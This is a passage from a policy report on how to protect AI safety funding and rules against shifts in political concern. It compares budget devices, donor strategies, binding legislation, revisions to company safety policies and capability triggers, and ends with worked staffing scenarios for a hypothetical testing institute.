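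Courts have since forced the bureau to request money, including $145 million for one quarter of 2026. In June an appeals court blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of its staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September a federal court in Oregon ruled that the refusal to request funds had been unlawful, though the government can appeal. It was at least the third such decision (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). But the lawsuits took more than a year, and by March 2026 the bureau had 1,174 employees, a third fewer than in 2024.

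An AI regulator with this kind of funding should receive it automatically each quarter, unless the legislature votes to stop it, from a source whose payments don't depend on its income. Even then, a hostile director could leave the money unspent. The arrangement suits a regulator that may have to act against companies with powerful allies. It is harder to justify for a research programme, which should have to show from time to time that its work is still useful.

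### Earmarked funds

An earmarked fund reserves income from a particular source for a particular purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will continue. The US Nuclear Waste Fund still holds tens of billions of dollars, even though the project it was meant to pay for has stopped.

Under a 1982 law, nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, or roughly $750 million a year. In return, the government promised to start taking away their used fuel by 1998. In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a permanent storage site. Nevada fought the plan for decades, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped paying for the work soon afterwards. In 2013 a federal court told the department to stop charging for a service it no longer planned to provide, and the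 fee fell to zero in 2014.

The fund now holds more than $40 billion, but the department needs an appropriation before it can spend any of it. Under American budget rules, spending from the fund had to compete with other programmes, while the fees made the deficit look smaller each year. Legislators therefore had a reason to collect the money without spending it. The power companies sued over the missed deadline and have won more than $10 billion in damages, which taxpayers pay from a separate account.

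A levy on AI developers could go the same way. If a law reserved the money for testing chatbots, the money couldn't be spent on AI systems that design other AI systems, even if those later became the main danger. The law should instead define the purpose broadly, as finding and reducing serious harm from AI, and let the institute spend the income without a further vote. It should also specify what happens to the money if the work ends.

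### Borrowing against pledges

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation turns promises of future aid into money for vaccines today. Since 2006, Britain, France and other governments have signed legally binding pledges to pay it over many years, in some cases 20 or more. The facility sells bonds to investors, passes the proceeds to the vaccine alliance Gavi, and repays the investors as the governments pay what they pledged.

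The amount a government can raise this way depends on the interest rate:

money available now = yearly pledge × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

If a government pledges £20 million a year for ten years and the interest rate is 4 percent, the facility can raise about £162 million at once. The government eventually pays £200 million, so the early start costs £38 million in interest. In practice, the facility borrows less than the full amount to reassure investors.

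This is one of the strongest devices available, because a donor that broke its pledge would be breaking a contract and alarming the bond market. The facility has raised billions of dollars and repaid its investors through several changes of government. But a donor can still cut other aid to pay for its pledge. The arrangement also leads to a later drop in vaccine funding, when donors' payments go to investors instead. Its main benefit is the commitment, since a government with good credit could borrow the money itself, usually more cheaply.

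For AI safety, this suits a single large purchase that has to come early, such as a secure computing centre where testers can examine dangerous models, but it is a bad way to pay salaries. Having the money early is worth the interest if AI develops quickly, but the government will be paying for the building for years even if it turns out to be unsuitable.

### Promising to buy a result

Under an advance purchase commitment, the buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, or that companies don't yet make enough of. The developer bears most of the risk of failure, as VaxGen did. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, by Fan, Kim and colleagues, lists such commitments among the ways to encourage companies to develop vaccines.

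The best-known example concerns pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and kills many young children in poor countries. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion for vaccines against it. Manufacturers received about $7 for each of their early doses and agreed to supply further doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. Large-scale supply to poor countries began in 2010, and the vaccine has since reached well over 100 million children.

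It is hard to say how much of this the commitment caused. The first two suppliers had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so the commitment mainly encouraged them to build factories and sell at low prices. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a promise of payment can bring about a discovery. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières also argued that it overpaid two large companies.

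The commitment worked as a contract because the buyers could specify what they wanted. The vaccine had to protect against the strains behind most serious disease in the target countries, and an independent committee checked whether each product qualified. Countries also had to request the vaccine and usually pay a small part of the price, so a product that met the specification but was useless would have sold badly. Without a clear specification, the buyer can refuse to pay for good work or have to pay for something useless, and developers who know this will trust the promise less.

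Most of what people want from AI safety research fails this test. Nobody can yet write a specification for "a method that keeps very capable AI under human control" that an independent committee could check. A developer might meet a simpler target, such as a score on a published benchmark, without making any model safer.

A few narrower products could qualify. A buyer could promise £50 million for a tool that detects backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret cue triggers in a model. The tool might have to find 95 percent of the backdoors in models that independent testers had prepared and kept secret, with few false alarms. A buyer could also clearly specify tamper-resistant chips that report how companies use them, or a secure facility that can test ten models at once.

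The backdoor tool may find backdoors that testers plant more easily than those that a hostile programmer hides or that arise in training by accident. It may also go out of date sooner than a vaccine, which can stay useful for years, because new models appear every few months. The buyer should therefore pay part of the price each time a testing institute chooses to use the tool on a new model. This would work like the payment per dose for a vaccine, and the payments would stop when the tool stopped being useful.

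### What donors can do

Donors can bind themselves without legislation. All their options require them to spend less now, or give up the freedom to change course, in return for steadier support later. The downside is greatest if transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives within a few years.

**Endowments.** An endowment invests a large gift and spends the returns. Once the gift is irrevocable, it is normally safe if the donor has a change of heart or later goes bankrupt. However, a court may recover a gift made shortly before the donor went bankrupt, and bad investments can shrink the fund. The main drawback is delay, because the institute receives the money at once but spends it slowly. If a £250 million endowment earns 4 percent a year above inflation, the institute can spend about £10 million a year without reducing the fund's real value.

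| Spending plan | Yearly spending | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Returns only, for ever | £10 million | £250 million |
| Everything over 20 years | £18 million | £205 million |
| Everything over ten years | £31 million | £137 million |
| Everything over five years | £56 million | Nothing |

If transformative AI arrives in year five, the permanent endowment will have spent £50 million on preparing for it and still hold £250 million. Some of that remaining money may be useful afterwards, but it can no longer pay for research that was needed before the AI arrived. A fund that plans to spend everything over 10 or 15 years is a reasonable compromise for most AI safety work. A permanent endowment makes more sense for needs such as a university post, which society will probably have whatever happens.

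**Reserves and notice periods.** A reserve is money an organisation keeps to survive the loss of a funder. The amount it needs depends on how much warning it will get:

months of spending to hold = largest funder's share of the budget × (months to replace the funder − months of notice)

An institute that gets 65 percent of its money from one donor and would need a year to replace that donor should hold almost eight months' spending in reserve. If the donor promises six months' notice, the institute needs only about four. Many AI safety groups depend on the same few fortunes, so if their donors' wealth fell, the groups would take longer to replace lost funding and would need larger reserves.

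A multi-year grant gives more protection than a notice period. In a rolling three-year grant, the donor adds a new third year every year, so an organisation that loses its support still has two years left. This protects the organisation if the donor loses interest, especially if the grant is legally enforceable, but it offers little protection if the donor runs out of money, as happened with the FTX Future Fund.

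Reserves have little downside even if AI advances quickly, because four months' spending is a small part of a programme's total and the organisation can use it in an emergency. Long grants could have a larger downside, because a three-year grant made in 2026 might keep money tied to a project chosen that year until after the most important decisions have been made. Donors could avoid this by guaranteeing salaries and leaving the choice of projects open.

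**Selling AI shares.** Donors whose wealth is in AI companies can sell some of their shares and buy safer assets. Suppose a donor has £100 million in AI shares, which will either triple in value or halve, while safer assets will grow by 10 percent in both cases.

| Plan | If AI shares triple | If AI shares halve |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the shares | £300 million | £50 million |
| Sell £55 million of them | £196 million | £83 million |
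| Sell all of them | £110 million | £110 million |

A donor who sells everything gives up £190 million if AI shares triple, just when safety work may be most urgent. But the extra money may come too late for work with a long lead time. A donor whose wealth triples in 2029 can buy computing power that year, but can't hire researchers whose training needed funding in 2026 and didn't get it.

So a donor should sell enough to cover the core staff and grants it has promised, and hold the rest for things it can buy quickly. In the example, selling £55 million secures about £60 million whatever happens to AI shares. Stakes in private companies can be hard to sell, and sales may incur tax, though American donors can often avoid the tax by giving the shares to a charity that then sells them. Donors should start selling before they need the money, so that they aren't forced to sell in a crash.

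### Comparing the devices

| Device | Strength of the bind | Cost in flexibility | Known failure | Best use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance appropriation | Medium; a later vote can undo it | Low for one or two years, higher for ten | Congress moved 41% of BioShield's reserve | A testing institute's core budget, one or two years ahead |
| Industry fees | Medium; legislators still set limits and renewals | Medium; the payers gain influence | The FDA lost 3,500 posts despite its fees | Routine testing and inspection under a fixed formula |
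| Funding outside the yearly budget | Strong against budget committees, weak against a hostile director | High; politicians find mistakes harder to correct | The CFPB's director stopped asking for money | A regulator with legal powers over large companies |
| Earmarked fund | Strong on keeping the money, weak on spending it | High if the purpose is narrow | More than $40 billion sits idle in the Nuclear Waste Fund | A levy with a broad purpose and automatic spending |
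| Borrowing against pledges | Very strong; a contract backs it | High; repayments last for years | No default, but later pledges go to investors | A secure computing centre or other early construction |
| Advance purchase commitment | Strong if the specification is clear | Low if the product fails, higher if needs change | VaxGen never delivered its vaccine | Narrow tools that independent testers can check |
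| Endowment | Very strong after an irrevocable gift | High if AI advances quickly | Market losses, or a purpose that goes out of date | University posts; otherwise a fund that spends out in ten to 15 years |
| Reserve | Medium; managers can spend it early | Low | Too small when many donors fail together | Every organisation with one dominant funder |
| Multi-year grant with notice | Medium; it fails if the donor does | Medium | FTX's unpaid grants | Core research staff |
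| Selling AI shares | Strong once the donor has sold | High if AI shares soar | Donors who wait may have to sell in a crash | Covering promises a donor has already made |

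## Choosing arrangements that protect mandates and rules

A testing institute needs protection for its mandate and the rules it applies, as well as for its budget, because secure funding is of little use if ministers can tell it to stop testing or companies can ignore its results. Governments and companies tend to make their strictest safety promises while people are alarmed, but most of the burden of keeping them comes later, when fewer people are watching.

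### Why sincere promises fail

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still do worse than one that has committed itself to a rule in advance. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, defending them is the better choice. People foresee this and build anyway. This problem is called time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan changes when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody has learned anything new.

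Suppose a new AI model would bring a country £500 million in benefits. It would also cause an average of £300 million in harm unless its developer spends £100 million on safeguards during training. The government announces that it will block any model trained without these safeguards. The table shows what the country gains or loses, in millions of pounds.

| | Developer added safeguards | Developer skipped them |
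|---|---|---|
| Government allows release | 400 | 200 |
| Government blocks release | −100 | 0 |

If the developer skips the safeguards, a minister who blocks the model gives up £200 million, so the minister will probably allow it. The developer expects this and skips them, saving £100 million. If the law required the minister to block any model without safeguards, the developer would add them, the country would gain £400 million, and the minister would not need to block the model.

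This argument depends on legislators knowing the right rule in advance. If the safeguards turn out not to work, the law makes developers waste £100 million each time, while a minister with discretion could drop the requirement. Binding rules are therefore most useful where the temptation to give way is predictable and the right action is already clear.

### Passing a law and keeping it

The political scientist John Kingdon (1984) argued that major laws pass when people take a problem seriously, a worked-out proposal is available and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called this a policy window. These windows close quickly, so people who start drafting after a disaster are often too late.

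Political support for regulating AI has already risen and fallen once. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a time when OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful models and governments met for the first AI safety summit. The American government later turned against frontier AI rules and opposed states' attempts to pass their own. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the latest shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unusually strong hacking abilities. Congress was still slow to act. Eleven AI bills passed committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

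Passing a law does not ensure that it lasts. Eric Patashnik (2008), another political scientist, studied what happened to American reforms in the years after Congress enacted them. Airline deregulation, enacted in 1978, survived. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, and airlines bought aircraft and built route networks suited to the new rules, so reversing the reform would have cost them a lot. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks, but it left the committees that grant them in place and gave few people a strong reason to defend the reform. Congress soon began adding new tax breaks.

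An AI testing law might last the way airline deregulation has if insurers, auditors and developers organised their businesses around it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This could create a group with an interest in keeping audits, though the group would defend useless audits as hard as useful ones.

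### A law without a budget

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office, which produced about 750 reports. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they looked for savings and began with Congress's own spending. Congress stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995.

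Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law. A House committee proposed $6 million to revive it in 2019, but Congress did not provide the money. Critics had some reasonable complaints, including that reports often arrived too late to affect a vote and that other bodies could do the work. But the office was also easy to close because nobody outside Congress needed anything from it, such as an approval or a payment.

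If developers could not release a model without a testing institute's approval, they would want the institute to have enough staff, which would make it harder to underfund. But an underfunded institute might also approve models without testing them properly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a proposed American testing requirement would carry real force only if the government's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

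### The British Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires ministers to set a limit on greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years ahead, after taking advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. If they choose a different limit from the one it recommends, they must say why. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and ministers must reply.

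The Act has outlasted a financial crisis and several changes of government. Britain met its first three emissions limits, which covered 2008 to 2022, and in 2019 Parliament raised the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut to net zero. The recession and the pandemic helped by reducing emissions, and it is hard to separate the Act's effect from that of carbon prices and cheaper wind power.

Ministers have been worse at planning for future limits. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts that Britain needed to meet its 2030 target. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans did not satisfy the Act. The judges could not force anyone to cut emissions, but ministers did have to write new plans and show their reasoning.

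In 2026 the UK's Climate Change Act is still in force, but the main parties no longer all support it. Only a handful of MPs voted against it in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it, and Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero. The Act gave ministers until the end of June 2026 to set the emissions limit for 2038 to 2042, which several later governments will have to manage. Any of them could repeal the Act with a simple majority. So far, the Act has worked well at preventing neglect by governments that accept its goal, but it offers much less protection against a government that rejects that goal.

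### The postponed deadlines of the EU AI Act

The EU wrote starting dates into its AI Act in 2024, then changed some of them before they arrived.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

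Developers of existing systems also got a few more months to start labelling AI-generated content.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amended and approved it as an ordinary law. The Commission wanted the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Some countries had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the Commission wanted to reduce costs for European companies. Digital rights groups saw the delay as a concession to industry and to American pressure.

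The Commission had first proposed a kind of trigger, under which the high-risk rules would start six or 12 months after it declared the standards ready, with final dates in case that never happened. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead, so that companies could plan.

Missing standards are a fair reason for delay, since a small company can't easily comply with rules that nobody has explained. But companies help to write those standards, and they may work more slowly if they expect late standards to postpone the rules. The procedure did offer some protection, because changing the dates took months of public debate and votes in two institutions, and the powers over the most capable models remained in place.

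### How companies revised their promises

A company can change its safety policy much more easily. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research failed within a year, and the main developers have since rewritten their broader safety frameworks. In these documents, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Date | Company | Main change | Effect |
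|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended a level of security for each dangerous ability, but said its own adoption might depend on rivals | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a weapons threshold and split its threshold for automated AI research | Mostly tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Mostly looser |
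| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded more kinds of insider from its security standard | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation, and safety reviews for some internal uses | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause, and added regular risk reports | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let an outside trust request external reviews | Tighter |

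OpenAI could use its exception only if it announced the change, judged that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's February revision was the largest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding measures are now in the second group, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model.

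Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. However, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the promise because of a forecast, before any rival had forced it to. Time inconsistency may explain part of this, since pausing looked like a small sacrifice in 2023 and would have been a very large one by 2026. But the company had also learned how hard the stricter security measures were to build.

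Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund first opposed the change but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

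The new goals are public but not binding, though the company has met some of them. For example, by its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early.

Legislators have begun to give these documents some legal force. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, and Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

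### Anthropic's delay as a test of voluntary restraint

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

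The six-week delay shows that a company can hold back without a rule forcing it to. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay had a much smaller effect on AI progress, because Anthropic's other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI development to estimate how much different measures would postpone two milestones.

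| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About two weeks later | About four weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About two months later | 3.5 to five months later |

Lifland estimated that the six-week training delay alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the model probably understates this slightly. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress, but the company has adopted it only as an experiment. The pause's main purpose was to improve security and alignment, so it could succeed even if it delayed dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

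It is harder to know whether the pause was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have moved its computers to other work anyway. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of its employees. These evaluators may be able to settle the question. Amodei said the delay could last longer if "we are not satisfied" with progress by January, which leaves the company to judge its own work.

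This is an easy test because Anthropic acted when concern about AI was high and Congress was considering new laws, so restraint could improve its reputation and influence. A harder test would be whether it keeps the 14-day wait in a year when AI gets little attention and a competitor is ahead.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also meant to outlast changes in sentiment. It elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, so they have less to gain than investors from a rushed release. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Trust's power has no end date, but that a special share controlled by the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

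The Trust gained more direct influence over safety in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes. These powers are useful because they do not depend on management asking for help.

But the Trust mostly chooses the people who make the decisions. It already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the trustees may well have agreed with the change. The company can also amend the arrangement. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the board took him back within five days of dismissing him. Trustees who want to stop a dangerous project would need support inside the company as well as votes.

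### What triggers can measure

Triggers can reduce the courage needed to act when a condition is met, because someone has already decided what should happen. They work only if people can measure the condition and trust whoever judges whether it has been met.

| Condition | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Easy to count | Developers can stay just below the limit or use computing more efficiently |
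| Score on a test of dangerous abilities | Closer to the actual danger | Poor testing lowers the score, and a model may recognise the test |
| Serious incidents | Hard to dispute once public | The harm has already happened, and companies may not report it |
| Speed of AI progress | Can reveal a general acceleration | Requires a guess about normal progress |

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult the last of these is. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two normally would. If normal progress multiplies a model's effective training resources by *g* each year, the threshold is *g*², so normal growth of nine-fold gives a threshold of 81-fold. But if one expert puts normal growth at seven-fold and another at 12-fold, their thresholds are 49-fold and 144-fold, and they could disagree for a long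 time about whether AI has met the threshold.

The company's record also shows that thresholds can change. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced this threshold with the higher one. There was a good reason to replace the old test, which had become very subjective, but the new policy also dropped an obligation that the company might soon have had to meet.

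On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a document dated the day before, the company said its latest model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second a single model. An earlier outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

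An outside judge is valuable here because strict triggers give companies a reason not to declare that they have crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force them to pause. Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting its policy. A company can also miss a crossed threshold by accident. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had run one set of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

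Even a test run honestly will raise false alarms. Suppose ten out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It will flag eight dangerous models and nine safe ones. If the government requires a second, independent test of the same quality before it acts, only about one in eight of the remaining alarms will be false, but the two tests together will catch an average of only 6.4 of the ten dangerous models. The first alarm should therefore trigger a cheap and quick response, such as extra testing staff and a short delay. Blocking a model for months should require stronger evidence.

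### Would the American bills last?

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The comparison below is based on the account by Hashim and colleagues and covers only how well each would survive a loss of interest.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House |
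| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Government safety standards, and possible limits on the speed of progress |

The MONITOR Act has the most durable default because developers need approval to release a model. A regulator without staff would hold up every release, giving developers a reason to ask Congress to fund the regulator, though they might also ask Congress to abolish the requirement. Under the other two bills, officials have to intervene to stop a model, so more models are released when the regulator is weak or unwilling to act.

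A law that only one party supports is more likely to be repealed when the other takes power. The SAFE AI Act has the broadest cross-party support, but only one Republican supports it, which offers little protection. The first version of the FRONTIER Act had a Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revised version.

Patashnik's work suggests that private testing organisations would have a commercial reason to defend the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, but they would also have a reason to please the developers who hire them. Government evaluators avoid that conflict, though a hostile administration could leave their posts empty.

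Timing is the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office. An administration that had no part in the law could then decide how to begin enforcing it.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state such as California could keep its own rules if federal enforcement weakened. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Any of the three proposals that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again while concern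 is still high.

### The case against binding the future

Voters choose a government partly to change what the last one did. If each government could bind the next, elections would matter less, and a bad rule might do the most harm to people who were too young to vote when it passed. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, because he calculated that most adults alive when it passed would be dead by then.

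The objection is stronger for laws that legislators write in a panic. They know less about the danger than their successors will, and they may overestimate it. Large developers can also shape rules that are written in a hurry, then benefit for years because new competitors can't afford to comply.

In AI, tests can also become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. That was a reasonable way to identify the most capable models in 2024, but developers have since found ways to get more capability from the same amount of training, and from extra computing when the model is in use. In a press release published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent testing, warned that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". A regulator busy with an obsolete test may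 miss a new danger, and a developer that passes the test may look safer than it is.

These are good reasons to avoid rules that nobody can change. But most of the devices in this section leave a majority free to change its mind, and only prevent a rule from disappearing because nobody paid attention. Britain's Parliament can repeal the Climate Change Act, and the EU did move its deadlines.

Review dates force legislators to reconsider a law when they know more. Before each review, an independent body should report on whether the tests still detect real dangers. The law can also let the regulator update technical details between reviews, as the EU's law does for its computing threshold.

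**Default renewal** keeps a law in force after a review unless legislators vote to end it. An expiry date, by contrast, can end a law that almost everyone supports. American rules on protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists expired in July 2023, days after the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, because one senator objected to a quick vote. A law that needs renewal every five years, with a 90 percent chance each time, has a 66 percent chance of getting through four renewals. An expiry date is still better for emergency powers that could do serious harm if a government kept them too long.

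**Duties to explain** let a government depart from expert advice if it publishes its reasons. They suit AI because the experts will sometimes be wrong. For example, a minister could allow a model that failed a test, but would have to publish the result and explain why the benefits were worth the risk. A minister who doesn't mind criticism can give a vague explanation, so a court or parliamentary committee needs the power to send a poor explanation back.

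These replies do less to answer the democratic objection when the binding is private. However well an AI company's founders and trustees choose, voters can't remove them. For decisions that affect everyone, a law that voters can change has a better claim to be obeyed than a private commitment, even if the law is easier to undo.

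## Testing a plan against rising and falling concern

A planner can test a funding plan on paper by running it through a few good and bad years. For example, an invented testing institute has a budget of £60 million a year. Each member of staff costs £0.2 million, including a share of computing and rent, so it employs 300 experienced people. After an alarm in year 1, the institute receives a one-off £120 million, which it may carry forward. The figures resemble the top-up that HM Treasury announced for Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2026.

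New recruits take a year to learn the work, so in the example they contribute nothing in their first year and are fully productive from their second.

### Three ways to spend the extra money

Plan A spends the £120 million in two years, Plan B spreads it over four, and Plan C over all six. Each plan costs £480 million in total. The numbers in brackets are staff, calculated by dividing each year's spending by £0.2 million.

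| Year | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120m (600) | £90m (450) | £80m (400) |
| 2 | £120m (600) | £90m (450) | £80m (400) |
| 3 | £60m (300) | £90m (450) | £80m (400) |
| 4 | £60m (300) | £90m (450) | £80m (400) |
| 5 | £60m (300) | £60m (300) | £80m (400) |
| 6 | £60m (300) | £60m (300) | £80m (400) |

Leaving out everyone in their first year gives the number of experienced staff.

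| Year | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 600 | 450 | 400 |
| 3 | 300 | 450 | 400 |
| 4 | 300 | 450 | 400 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| 6 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| **Total by end of year 2** | **900** | **750** | **700** |
| **Total over six years** | **2,100** | **2,250** | **2,300** |

There is a quicker way to get the six-year totals, because each recruit costs the institute one year's pay without useful work:

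experienced staff-years = total spending / cost per person − number of recruits

The £480 million pays for 2,400 staff-years under every plan. Plan A recruits 300 people, Plan B 150 and Plan C 100, which accounts for the whole difference between them.

The steady plan, Plan C, is best over six years, but only slightly, and it does not overtake Plan B until year 6. If the danger arrives at the end of year 2, the surge is clearly best, with 29 percent more experienced work done than under Plan C. If the danger will come either then or after year 6, and protection is proportional to the experienced work done beforehand, the three plans are equally good when the chance of the early date is exactly one in two. The surge is best if the early date is more likely than that.

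### When the base budget halves

Now suppose concern fades and the government halves the base budget in years 3 and 4 without warning. The managers keep to their plan until the reserve runs out, then spend whatever they receive. The table shows spending in millions of pounds, with the year-end reserve in brackets.

| Year | Base budget | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 120 (60) | 90 (90) | 80 (100) |
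| 2 | 60 | 120 (0) | 90 (60) | 80 (80) |
| 3 | 30 | 30 (0) | 90 (0) | 80 (30) |
| 4 | 30 | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 60 (0) |
| 5 | 60 | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) |
| 6 | 60 | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) |

That spending pays for the following staff, with the number of experienced people in brackets.

| Year | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 (300) | 450 (300) | 400 (300) |
| 2 | 600 (600) | 450 (450) | 400 (400) |
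| 3 | 150 (150) | 450 (450) | 400 (400) |
| 4 | 150 (150) | 150 (150) | 300 (300) |
| 5 | 300 (150) | 300 (150) | 300 (300) |
| 6 | 300 (300) | 300 (300) | 300 (300) |
| **Experienced staff-years** | **1,650** | **1,800** | **2,000** |

The cut removes £60 million, which would have paid for 300 staff-years. Under Plan C, the institute loses those 300 staff-years. Under Plans A and B it loses 450, because it dismisses trained people and then has to train 150 newcomers in year 5.

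Plan B's managers could have done better if they had known that the cut would last two years. They could have shrunk to 300 people at the start of year 3 and used the reserve to keep them, which would have given 1,950 experienced staff-years. A manager facing a sudden cut should therefore work out how long the reserve can support the core, rather than just carry on with the old plan.

The steady plan also depends on the government leaving the reserve alone. If the government takes the reserve at the start of year 3 as well as halving the budget, the totals become 1,650 for Plan A, 1,500 for Plan B and 1,450 for Plan C. Plan A, the surge, does best in this case because it has no reserve left to take by then. The risk is realistic, since Congress moved 41 percent of the BioShield reserve. If the budget cut is certain, Plan C still does better than Plan A over six years as long as the chance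 of losing the reserve is below about 64 percent.

### A regulator that grew for work that never came

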